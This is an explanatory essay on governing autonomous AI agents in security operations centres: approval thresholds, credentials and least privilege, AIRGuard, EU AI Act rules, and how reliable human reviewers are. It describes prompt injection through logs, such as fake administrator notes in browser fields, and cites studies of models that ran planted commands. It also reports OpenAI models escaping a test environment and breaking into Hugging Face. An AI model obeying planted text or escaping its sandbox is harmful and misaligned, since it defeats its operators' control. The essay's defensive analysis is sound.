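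The value of *p* should come from how often similar verdicts have proved right in that SOC, because an agent's stated confidence can be badly wrong. In the 10,000-alert example, only 19% of the flags were real attacks, which is still well above the 4% at which isolating a laptop breaks even. If every flag concerned a laptop, isolating them all would prevent about $237,500 of damage but wrongly disconnect 199 people, at a cost of about $40,000.

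Slankamenac's standard is much stricter. He told IT-Online that leadership might have to accept that "maybe one or two percent" of automatic actions will be mistakes, which means that at least 98% must be right. With the figures above, a SOC that held laptop isolation to this standard would let many attackers continue to spare employees a fairly small inconvenience. But $200 may be too low an estimate of *C*, because employees who are repeatedly disconnected for no reason may start looking for ways round the security software.

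*D* depends on how long approval takes. If an analyst answers within two minutes, the attacker has little time to do damage, so the case for acting at once is weaker. If nobody is on duty at night, ransomware might do $5 million of damage before anyone answers, and the server's threshold would fall from 91% to about 9%. An organisation could therefore allow the agent more autonomy at night than during the day, or pay for a night shift.

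The formula assumes that the action stops the attack completely. Isolating Dana's laptop would not do that, because the intruder had other ways in. If isolation prevented only a fifth of the $5,000 in damage, the threshold would rise from 4% to about 17%.

It also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer would approve half of the wrong isolations anyway, waiting prevents only the other half, and the server's threshold falls from 91% to about 83%.

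### Milder responses

An agent usually has options between isolating a machine and leaving it alone. Dan Brostron, a strategist at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, told SC Media that quarantining computers or disabling accounts can be very disruptive when the detection is wrong. He prefers automated playbooks that can remove some of the user's privileges, require stronger proof of identity or put the computer in a restricted "risk state" while an analyst investigates. He was describing his employer's products, but the idea is sound regardless of the vendor.

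An agent can take similar steps on accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks* (2026), one vendor's agent can end all of a user's active sessions and cancel the tokens that would let an intruder back in without a password. It can also make the user set up multi-factor authentication again and, in higher-risk cases, restrict or suspend the account until an analyst reviews it. In the hospital, ending only the foreign session and asking for a second proof of identity would stop an intruder who had only the password. The doctor could keep working, provided she could give the second proof in seconds without calling the help desk.

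Suppose the agent can block the production server's connections to unfamiliar outside addresses while leaving its connections to customers alone. A mistaken block costs $20,000, compared with $500,000 for mistaken full isolation, and a correct block prevents $35,000 of the $50,000 in damage. The threshold for the block is therefore 20,000 ÷ 55,000, or about 36%. Full isolation would prevent the remaining $15,000 but add $480,000 to the cost of a mistake, so it is the better choice only above about 97%. Between 36% and 97%, the agent should impose the block and ask a person whether to isolate the server fully.

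Real organisations seldom have figures this precise. *Survivor* (2019) describes a system that chooses responses to an intrusion that keep a service's core functions running with the least loss of availability. Its designers rated losses with words such as "low" and "high" because they assumed that accurate asset values and data on past intrusions would be missing. A SOC can apply the threshold with similarly rough estimates. If it can't tell which of *C* and *D* is larger, it should look for a response with a smaller *C* before debating exact percentages.

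### What the threshold leaves out

An average cost *C* of $500,000 might mean that every wrong isolation costs about that much, or that 99 out of 100 cost almost nothing and the other one costs $50 million and bankrupts the company. The formula treats these cases the same, but a bankrupt company can't recover its loss through better decisions later. It is safer to put a few actions off-limits first, whatever the value of *p*, and use the threshold for the rest. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) takes a related approach to detection, choosing settings that minimize the cost of false alarms while limiting the damage any one attack can do.

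The formula also treats each decision as separate, although agents repeat their mistakes. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about backups being mistaken for data theft. If an agent isolated every server that ran a backup, the harm could be far greater than the sum of isolating each server alone, because the spare servers would be offline too.

Attackers can also trigger the response on purpose. An intruder who knows that repeated failed logins will disable an account can lock out the finance director, or the SOC's own analysts, by typing wrong passwords. The agent would correctly detect an attack and still do what the attacker wanted. *p* would be close to 100%, but the formula would give the wrong answer because it leaves out any harm done by acting on a real attack.

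An attacker can also provoke a response by injecting prompts through the logs, a danger that *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* raises too. For every automatic action, an organisation should therefore ask what an attacker could gain by triggering it. An attacker would gain much more from getting an administrator's account disabled than from getting a laptop isolated.

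### What governments advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It recommends that a person approve high-impact actions and those where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets or the deletion of critical records. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until someone has reviewed them. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when it needs approval.

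The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. A second agent can catch some mistakes, as AIDA's did with the seven mail logins, but it is less useful against errors that all the agents share.

The Australian Signals Directorate evidently doesn't take the advice on non-sensitive tasks literally. A literal reading would rule out almost any agent in a SOC, because security logs are full of sensitive information. Its *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, also from May, suggests that AI could run several response playbooks at once "at machine speed" while people oversee the high-impact decisions.

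That document recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" but allows autonomous actions that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Isolating a laptop can fit both descriptions, because it changes the state of a system but can also be narrow and reversible. The most natural reading is that an organisation can approve a type of action in advance and then let the agent carry it out, as in Zeltser's Conditional level. The directorate doesn't say this explicitly, though, and a cautious auditor could insist on approval every time.

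In a statement of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the joint advice and applied it to cyber defence. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The directorate still described agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. But it advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses, keep approval points for riskier ones, ensure people can reverse the agent's actions where necessary, and widen autonomy only as confidence grows. The OpenAI test is indirect evidence about defensive agents, because the models had been told to attack and had fewer safeguards than usual. But it shows that an agent may reach its goal by a route nobody thought to forbid, which is a good reason to list permitted actions rather than forbidden ones.

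*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) similarly recommends "bounded autonomy" and explicit thresholds at which a person must step in.

### The dispute over autonomous response

Security vendors already sell agents that respond to alerts by themselves. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* reports that SentinelOne's system can investigate an alert, reach a verdict and carry out the response, while customers decide where it acts alone and where it stops for approval. The company argues that automation speeds up response, especially on nights and weekends, when people respond more slowly. It says the system handles more than 8,500 critical investigations a day.

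That number is a count of investigations, not responses. The announcement does not include figures on how often the agent acted without approval or how often customers had to reverse its actions. The new workflow features were also still weeks from general release.

Blackpoint Cyber makes a narrower claim. Its agent contains attacks on Microsoft and Google accounts in less than two minutes on average, and acts alone only on high-confidence threats, according to Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026). That is well below ReliaQuest's 18 minutes, but the announcement doesn't define high confidence or report how many legitimate users the agent has locked out. Pondurance goes further and describes its service as running "entirely autonomously".

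Others think complete autonomy is the wrong goal. Dan Petrillo of the security firm BlueVoyant, writing in Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, argues that real SOCs have noisy detections and evidence scattered across many tools. Months of logs may be missing, or a firewall update may break the software that reads them. He would let AI recommend responses but have humans control whether they are carried out. BlueVoyant combines AI with human analysts, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, just as SentinelOne has in the opposite one.

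Petrillo's argument is strong against replacing the whole SOC, but weaker against letting an agent isolate one laptop. Missing logs make *p* less certain, but the threshold for isolating the laptop is only 4%, which leaves a good deal of room for uncertainty. Missing logs would be a much better reason to keep a person in charge of the production server, where the threshold is 91%.

Practitioners disagree about this too. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed considered automated response too risky, while another thought acting late was riskier than acting on a wrong verdict. Security chiefs in the same study considered automation essential because there were so many alerts. It is hard to tell how much these people disagree without knowing which actions each had in mind.

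*Trust, Then Autonomy*, a framework for evaluating security AI, criticises vendors for calling products "autonomous" when they still need a person for every action. A buyer should ask which actions the product takes alone, what limits apply to each, and what share of those actions customers later reversed. That share will miss some mistakes, because customers don't reverse errors they haven't noticed.

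A SOC can also gather its own evidence before removing an approval gate. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos, in PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, recommends reviewing an agent's decisions especially closely during the first 90 to 180 days. If the agent spends that time at the Supervised level, the SOC can estimate *p* from the share of proposed isolations that were justified, and use the time between request and answer to help estimate *D*. The SOC might find that 40% of the agent's laptop isolations were justified and that approval took 25 minutes on average. On the figures used here, that would be enough to remove the gate for laptops, but far from enough to remove it for the production server.

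## Where does the agent's authority come from, and how is it enforced?

People in the organisation that runs an agent give it authority through a credential, a piece of data that other systems accept as proof of what the holder may do. Attackers can influence what the model reads, and therefore what it requests, so software outside the model has to enforce the limits on the agent's authority.

### From the board to the credential

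Suppose a company lets its agent isolate staff laptops without approval. The board has made the chief information security officer responsible for protecting the company's systems. That officer signs a written policy, perhaps a row in Zeltser's matrix, that permits isolating a staff laptop when there is evidence of an active attack. The policy names the head of endpoint security as the permission's owner. The owner has an engineer create an account for the agent, with a role that allows it to isolate staff laptops. When the alert about Dana's laptop arrives, the harness logs in to that account and receives a token, which the isolation tool checks before isolating the laptop.

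Each step should leave the permission the same or make it narrower, but the last step can easily widen it. The software that controls the company's computers might have only one relevant permission, "manage devices", which allows isolating and wiping both laptops and servers. The policy covers only laptops, but an agent with that permission can also wipe a server, because the software checks only the credential. The owner should therefore test the credential itself, for instance by trying to isolate a spare server with it. If the product has no narrower permission, an engineer can build a small service that holds the broad credential and accepts only requests to isolate staff laptops.

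An investigator should also be able to trace the chain back from the record of an isolation to the token, the account, the policy and the person who signed the policy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires this of systems in which agents pass work to one another, with cryptographic proof that each agent's authority goes back to a grant from a human. Otherwise, a SOC may discover after a bad isolation that three agents were involved and that no record shows who allowed the last one to act.

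### Least privilege and separate identities

Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the permissions its task requires. This is easier to apply to an agent's actions than to the data it reads. The agent on Dana's case needs to isolate staff laptops and doesn't need to change firewall rules, but nobody could have predicted that it would need the login records of a warehouse computer. A SOC will usually have to give an agent fairly broad access to read security logs and be much stricter about everything else.

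The agent also needs its own account. If it borrows an analyst's, the logs will show that the analyst isolated the laptop, and nobody can disable the agent's access without locking out the analyst too. If it uses a shared administrator account, it gets all the permissions that the various administrators have needed.

A separate account raises a new question when an analyst asks the agent to do something, because the two may have different permissions. The safest rule is to allow only what both of them may do, and only where it concerns the case:

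$$\text{effective authority} = \text{agent's permissions} \cap \text{requester's permissions} \cap \text{scope of the case}$$

The symbol ∩ means intersection, which includes only what appears in every set. A junior analyst who isn't allowed to read the finance director's mailbox therefore can't read it by asking the agent. At 02:14 nobody is making a request, so the permission has to come from the written policy instead.

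Many tokens work for whoever holds them, and *Delegation Without Trust* lists the theft and reuse of such tokens among the main threats to agents. Giving tokens a short lifetime, such as fifteen minutes, limits how long a thief can use them. But it offers little protection against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need to steal the token. The agent uses it on the attacker's behalf, and the harness obtains a new one whenever the old one expires.

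### The confused deputy

Programs that misuse their own rights are an old problem. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write to the system directory where it kept usage statistics, and that directory also held the customers' billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

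Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It holds authority from one party, and another party tricks it into using that authority for the wrong purpose. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) applies his idea to the frameworks that developers use to build agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the failure in terms of a set *R* of permitted pairs, each consisting of a user or agent and a resource it may access. The agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

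$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad\text{but}\quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R$$

For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access for administrative work and returns the salaries. Limiting the agent to what the requester is allowed to do would prevent this.

That definition concerns a user who has logged in. Somebody who plants text in an email hasn't logged in as anyone, so there are no permissions to compare. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces how such text can still lead to an unauthorised payment:

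1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that an outsider wrote.
3. The message contains a request for a payment.
4. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user allowed only reading.
5. The second agent sends the payment request with a valid credential.
6. The payment service recognises the credential and pays.

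The payment service cannot detect the problem at step 6 because the limit disappeared at step 4 and everything the service can still check is in order. *DelegateGuard* (2026) prevents that kind of loss by allowing an agent that passes on work to narrow the permission but never add to it. Under this rule, the finance agent would have received permission only to read, and its payment would have failed.

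### A log entry with false authority

Unlike most office software, a SOC's agent reads emails, logs and malware because an attacker may have written them. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that an attacker can get text into the logs without an account or access to the network. Anyone can send a request to a public website, and the server will record the address requested, the name the browser gives for itself and any username the visitor tries, all of which the visitor chooses.

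Suppose someone probes a company's website for a flaw and, where the browser's name should go, writes a short note that appears to come from the SOC's administrator, saying that this traffic is approved and the alert can be closed. The server logs the request with the note in it, a detection rule raises an alert, and the agent reads the log. The log entry is good evidence that someone sent the note but no evidence that an administrator wrote it. The harness can check for a real exception in the system where only named people can record one.

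An analyst would rarely fall for this, because the note appears in a column headed "browser". A language model, however, receives its instructions and the log as one stream of text. The harness can label the log as untrusted, but the label only works if the model ignores any instructions in the log.

### How often the attacks work

Pandey and Bhujang tested this with GPT‑4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, without giving it any tools. They gave it synthetic logs and asked it to label each event, summarise it or recommend a response. Each combination of task, attack and defence included 120 malicious logs with planted text. They counted an attack as successful if, for example, the model labelled the event harmless, left the malicious activity out of the summary or recommended doing nothing.

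Crude instructions to ignore everything earlier never made the model label a malicious log harmless. False claims of authority, like the administrator's note, made the model mislabel 68% of malicious logs as harmless when it had no defences. Text that imitated the format of the SOC's own records was the most effective attack on summaries.

The study reports averages over four types of attack, but the attacker can choose the best one. The table therefore gives the success rate of the most effective attack for each task.

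| Defence | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending a response | Average over all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 27% |
| Labels that mark log fields as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17% |
| The same labels, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13% |
| The same labels, plus answers in a fixed format | 33% | 38% | 20% | 12% |

The fixed format has the best average, but it let through about twice as many false labels as marking the data as untrusted did on its own. The format restricts what the model can write after it has read the false claim. The summaries may be the larger danger in practice. In the undefended case where the attack succeeded 96% of the time, the model almost never called the event harmless outright. It omitted the attack or played it down, so a monitor that checked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly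 all of these failures.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that investigated faults in cloud systems and could run commands, which the test harness intercepted before they took effect. Shah planted commands in 32 logs and other records, disguising many as repair instructions, and ran each case five times. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, GPT‑4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal, and Llama is one that a SOC might choose to keep its logs in-house. Further security training can also change a model's resistance to planted commands.

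Telling the agents to report their findings without carrying out repairs reduced Llama's rate to 30% and every other model's to below 2%. That is a large reduction for one added instruction, but the instruction is unusable for an agent whose job is to respond to incidents. Microsoft's commercial filter caught 1 of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts when they appeared outside a log.

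Even Sonnet, which scored zero for word-for-word obedience, was probably influenced by the planted text. It noticed the text in 115 of 160 trials, yet in 31 it ran some other command that Shah's fairly crude classifier labelled dangerous. It ran none in 50 trials with harmless records. With 160 trials, the true rate of word-for-word obedience could also be as high as 2.3%. An attacker can easily make many attempts when every web request is logged, and if each attempt independently had a 2% chance of working, 100 attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success.

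These were not SOC agents, and Shah notes that real ones may have more restricted tools. Attacks have also succeeded against other security tools. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested agents that look for weaknesses in other systems, and reports that all 14 variants of an attack worked when the target server supplied the planted text. In *ALIBI* (2026), Choi, Jung and colleagues report that misleading text inside malware led Gemini 2.5 Pro to call 30 of 35 malicious files harmless. GPT‑5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 often kept their verdicts but rated the files as less severe.

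Shah's first recommendation is least privilege. An agent that can only read logs can't run an attacker's command, even if the attacker has manipulated it, but it can still give an analyst a false summary.

### AIRGuard, step by step

A SOC that wants its agent to act needs a check between the model's request and the tool. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on the principle that an agent may use outside text as information but never as authorisation. The browser note shows how the check would work, although the paper did not test a case like this.

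With the note in its input, the model generates a request to close the alert about the website. AIRGuard first rewrites the request in a standard form, called the normalised action. This has four parts: a capability (closing an alert), a target (this alert), an expected effect (the alert leaves the queue) and the material that most directly led to the request (the web server's log). Products have different names for the same operation, and the standard form lets one policy cover them all.

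AIRGuard then compares the action with an authority record. For a triage agent, the record might look like this:

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who granted the authority | The owner named in the SOC's policy |
| Subject | Who may use it | The triage agent, for this case only |
| Scope | Which targets it covers | Alerts about mail-server logins |
| Lifetime | When it ends | When the case closes |
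| Allowed capabilities | What the agent may do within the scope | Read logs, close alerts |
| Default | What happens to any other request | Ask a person |

The website alert is outside the scope, so the record doesn't cover the action. The note can't change this, because AIRGuard rejects any authority issued by a web page, a log or a tool's output. The record for a single step may be narrower than the record for the whole task, but never wider.

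For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk as low, ambiguous or high. It considers whether the task needs the action and whether the action resembles a known attack. It then chooses among seven responses: allow, audit, ask, inspect, sandbox, quarantine and block. A high risk estimate can turn "allow" into "ask" or "block", but a low one can't make up for missing authority:

$$\text{action not covered} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{decision} \neq \text{allow, whatever the risk estimate}$$

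This rule limits the damage if an attacker also manipulates the risk estimate. The administrator's note could mislead the estimator into not tightening the decision, but the agent would still have no more authority than the owner gave it.

Qin and colleagues are less clear about "audit", which in their examples lets an action proceed and logs it. They list it at one point among the responses to an action that the record doesn't cover, but elsewhere say that such actions need more than a routine audit. A SOC should decide whether audit alone is enough for these actions before connecting any response tools, because a log entry does little to prevent an unauthorised isolation.

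Finally, AIRGuard keeps a ledger of earlier actions and looks for dangerous sequences. Reading a password file and sending a message to an outside address may each be legitimate, but sending the message soon after reading the file suggests theft.

### What AIRGuard prevented, and what it cost

Qin and colleagues used two sets of tests. AgentTrap has 50 harmless tasks and 91 attacks, many of them hidden in add-on instructions and scripts that an agent loads. DTAP‑150 has 100 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones, involving files, code, finance, law and telecoms. Neither contains SOC tasks.

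| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | With AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 3.3% | 88% | 84% |
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 88% | 84% |
| AgentTrap, GPT‑5.4‑mini | 13.2% | 8.8% | 94% | 90% |
| AgentTrap, GPT‑5.3‑codex | 63.7% | 9.9% | 94% | 94% |
| DTAP‑150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 6% | 94% | 76% |
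| DTAP‑150, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 1% | 90% | 72% |
| DTAP‑150, GPT‑5.4‑mini | 22% | 4% | 86% | 75% |
| DTAP‑150, GPT‑5.3‑codex | 27% | 3% | 90% | 78% |

The reductions are large for most models. The exception is GPT‑5.4‑mini on AgentTrap, where AIRGuard reduced the number of successful attacks by only four. A rival defence, ARGUS, did worse there than no defence, which suggests that differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

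The paper's summary reports that Haiku completed 76% of the harmless tasks in DTAP‑150 with AIRGuard, compared with 52% and 42% with two rival defences. Without any defence, Haiku completed 94%, or 9 more of the 50 tasks than with AIRGuard. In a SOC, a task lost this way might be a search that never ran or an isolation that came too late. An organisation would have to measure this loss on its own cases, because harmless tasks make up a third of DTAP‑150 but probably nearly all of a SOC agent's work.

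In one comparison, enforcing AIRGuard's policy stopped more attacks than only stating it in the model's instructions. With the policy only in GPT‑5.4‑mini's instructions, attack success on DTAP‑150 fell from 22% to 17%, and the model still completed 86% of the harmless tasks. Full AIRGuard reduced attack success to 4%. This works only if AIRGuard can check each action before it takes effect. If a tool accepts a request to "run the ransomware playbook" and then isolates forty computers, AIRGuard cannot check those forty actions.

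### Rules fixed in advance and checks at the moment of action

The role assigned to the agent's account sets its permissions in advance. Engineers can read and test the role, and nothing written in a log can change it. But the same role applies to every case, so it has to include every permission that any case might need. In a company with 2,000 staff laptops, the role allows the agent to isolate any of them during any case, so an agent working on a case about LT‑0417 could isolate LT‑0471 by mistake.

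A check at the moment of action can use the case to limit the agent to LT‑0417. That would have caught the swapped digits, but it would also have stopped the agent from isolating the warehouse computer, which turned out to be part of the same attack. There has to be some way to add computers to the case. If the model can add them on its own, planted text can cause it to add the mail server. The harness could instead add a computer only after finding a connection in the login records between it and a computer already in the case. An intruder can create such connections on purpose, so a person should confirm the addition of any important computer.

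Action-time checks are also harder to predict, particularly when they rely on a model's judgement of risk. In three of the four attacks that Qin and colleagues describe in detail, AIRGuard stopped a harmful script on simpler grounds, because the task's authority did not include running programs. A fixed rule against running programs would have stopped these scripts too, provided that the agent didn't need to run programs for its other tasks.

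Fixed rules can also prevent the model from making certain decisions. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's network and had a language model triage the alerts. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks, and more when attackers had planted cover stories. Canale then let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the alert's risk score, which other software had calculated, was below 0.9. This rule recovered about a third of the dismissed attacks, but attackers who adapted their cover stories still got through.

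In Canale's final design, alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more skip the model and go straight to analysts. Over three simulated periods, 80% of detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model concluded. The model dismissed none of the 25 left to it, and an adaptive attacker failed in all 7 attempts to have one dismissed. Seven attempts are too few to show much, and the model dismissed four attacks in three further simulations. The 80% is stronger evidence, because planted text can't make the model close an alert it never receives.

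The two kinds of control work well together. The fixed role limits the agent to a broad group of computers, such as staff laptops, and the action-time check narrows that group to the computers in the case. If the action-time check fails, the agent can isolate the wrong laptop but not a server.

### When the agent had permission and was still wrong

Suppose an attacker typed the administrator's note as a username when logging in to a mail server, so that it appeared in a type of alert the agent is allowed to close. The issuer, scope and lifetime would all be in order, and the false claim would affect only the verdict. AIRGuard records that the request came from untrusted material, so it might still intervene, depending on its risk estimate. Qin and colleagues examined the AgentTrap attacks that got past AIRGuard and found that 5 of 8 with GPT‑5.4‑mini and 6 of 9 with GPT‑5.3‑codex succeeded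 because the guard had not recognised the decisive action as dangerous.

*DelegateGuard* proves a similar limit for data leaks. If a permission system ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends, it can't prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. For example, a SOC may allow its agent to send case reports to an outside incident-response firm. If a report happens to contain the payroll server's password, only a check of the content would stop the leak, because both the message and the recipient are authorised.

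This sort of failure can happen without an attacker. If the activity on Dana's laptop was part of a penetration test that nobody had mentioned to the SOC, the agent would have been authorised to isolate the laptop, but doing so would have been a mistake.

### Who answers for a wrong action?

Suppose an agent proposes isolating the server that takes customers' orders, an analyst approves, and the evidence later turns out to have come from planted text. The vendor built a harness that let the text mislead the model. The organisation that runs the agent (the deployer) gave it a credential that works on production servers. The analyst, as the approver, accepted the proposal.

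It seems fair to hold the deployer, the vendor and the analyst each responsible for what they could control. The deployer generally controls the most, because it decides what the agent can reach, and a vendor can't know which of a customer's servers processes orders. The vendor should answer for what a customer can't see or fix, such as whether a limit is enforced by code or only by an instruction, and whether an update has made the model easier to deceive. The analyst should answer for a decision made on the evidence shown, but hardly for a fault that the evidence didn't reveal. When the agent acts without case-by-case approval, the owner who signed the standing permission has in effect approved the action in advance, which is a good reason for the policy to name that owner.

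Contracts and national law will largely determine who pays for an agent's mistakes. Before an incident, a deployer should therefore settle questions such as who keeps the records of the agent's requests, how much notice the vendor gives before changing the model, and whether the contract caps the vendor's liability below the cost of a plausible mistake.

### Security agents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires both groups to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate their systems, regardless of the system's risk level, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. In a SOC, teaching analysts how planted text can shape an agent's proposals would be a sensible way to comply.

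The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which probably won't include most security agents. One high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But according to recital 55 (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website), components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance gives AI that monitors an energy grid's networks for attacks as an example of a system that is not high-risk.

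The system in that example only alerts staff and operates separately from the equipment that controls the grid, so the example doesn't cover an agent that can isolate a control-room computer. Under the July amendment, a component counts as a safety component if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", even if safety is not its purpose. This definition points towards including such an agent, although Recital 55 points towards exempting it. A recital guides interpretation but can't override the text of the law, so a grid operator shouldn't assume that an agent is exempt because it is marketed as a cybersecurity product. An agent that also repairs ordinary faults may not be "solely" for cybersecurity in any case.

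AI can also be classed as high-risk through regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an assessment by an independent body. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that would treat AI security components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. That document may predate the new definition, but a manufacturer that builds an agent into a device should take it seriously.

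Agents that watch employees may count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. An agent that scores every employee's likelihood of stealing data may well be covered, though one that checks whether someone stole Dana's password probably isn't. Providers can normally exempt a system from the list if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would also deny the exemption to systems that form part of an agentic system. The Commission's companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

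The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure and the monitoring of workers, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. If a grid operator signed a three-year contract for an agent today, the contract would still have almost two years left on the first of those dates.

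## When does human approval catch mistakes?

A reviewer is most likely to catch an agent's mistake when requests are few and the evidence is quick to check, but neither condition is guaranteed. In one trial, professional analysts missed about half of the errors planted in an agent's verdicts. They also missed far more attacks when the agent had labelled the attacks harmless than when they worked without the agent.

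### Before, during or afterwards

A person can approve an action before it takes effect, watch the agent work with the power to interrupt it, or audit the record later. (Zeltser's "Supervised" level means approval beforehand, despite its name.)

| Form of oversight | What the person sees | How long they have | Errors they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The proposed action, its target and the evidence so far | Until the deadline for an answer, while any attacker carries on | Any wrong action the agent proposes |
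| Supervision with power to interrupt | Actions as they happen | Seconds or minutes | The remaining steps of a sequence |
| Audit afterwards | The whole record, and often the outcome | Hours or days | Repeats of the mistake, and any harm still to come |

If isolating Dana's laptop needs approval, an analyst can phone to ask whether a penetration test is under way before she loses her connection. A supervisor would probably see the isolation only after it happened. Supervision is more useful for long sequences of actions. If an agent isolates fifty computers in ten seconds, nobody can react in time, but if the harness spaces the isolations ten seconds apart, a supervisor who needs a minute to spot the mistake can prevent more than forty of them.

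Requiring human approval for response actions cannot catch attacks the agent dismisses, because the agent never proposes an action against them. In Canale's simulation, the attacks that the model dismissed disappeared from the analysts' queue. An audit of closed alerts can find such errors, but only after the attacker has had more time.

### When the agent's verdict is wrong

The most direct evidence on reviewers comes from Microsoft, which tested its own phishing agent. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts each sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent, while another saw its verdict on each email and a short reason. (A third group had its emails in the agent's order without knowing it.)

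The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing some verdicts and adding plausible reasons for them. Each analyst's queue included one attack wrongly judged "not malicious" and one harmless email wrongly judged "malicious", but only the group with the agent saw the verdicts.

Among analysts working alone, 17% missed the attack, compared with 46% of those given the agent's false reassurance. The false accusation made much less difference. Among analysts who received it, 54% called the harmless email malicious, but so did 48% of those working alone, and a gap of six points could easily be chance.

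Bono concludes that analysts do not simply accept the agent's accusations without checking them. Analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails than those without it, but they still accepted more than half of its false accusations.

Bono also argues that the agent should close the emails it considers harmless, as Microsoft's product already does, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway. The time saved would let analysts find 3.1 to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, depending on the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails. But with an agent that caught 80% of attacks, the analysts and agent together caught 70%, compared with 79% for analysts alone. The gap shrank to four points after an adjustment for experience and was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that closing the emails is safe. A SOC could instead hide the agent's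 verdict until the analyst has reached one.

Other fields show a similar pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and was not statistically significant.

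Some evidence also suggests that experts are less easily misled. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found excessive trust in automated advice in nine studies but not in four others. All four gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and the effect was much weaker in those of the nine that did so too. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases caught most of the AI's mistakes. But Bono's analysts were also professionals and were paid extra for accuracy, yet false reassurance nearly tripled the share who missed the attack.

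### After the three-hundredth request

Bono's analysts judged only 25 emails each, so their results are weak evidence about how somebody performs after months of approving requests. An older review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

Habituation to approval prompts is easier to see outside SOCs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. These counts do not show how often review works, because people rarely file a report when it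 does.

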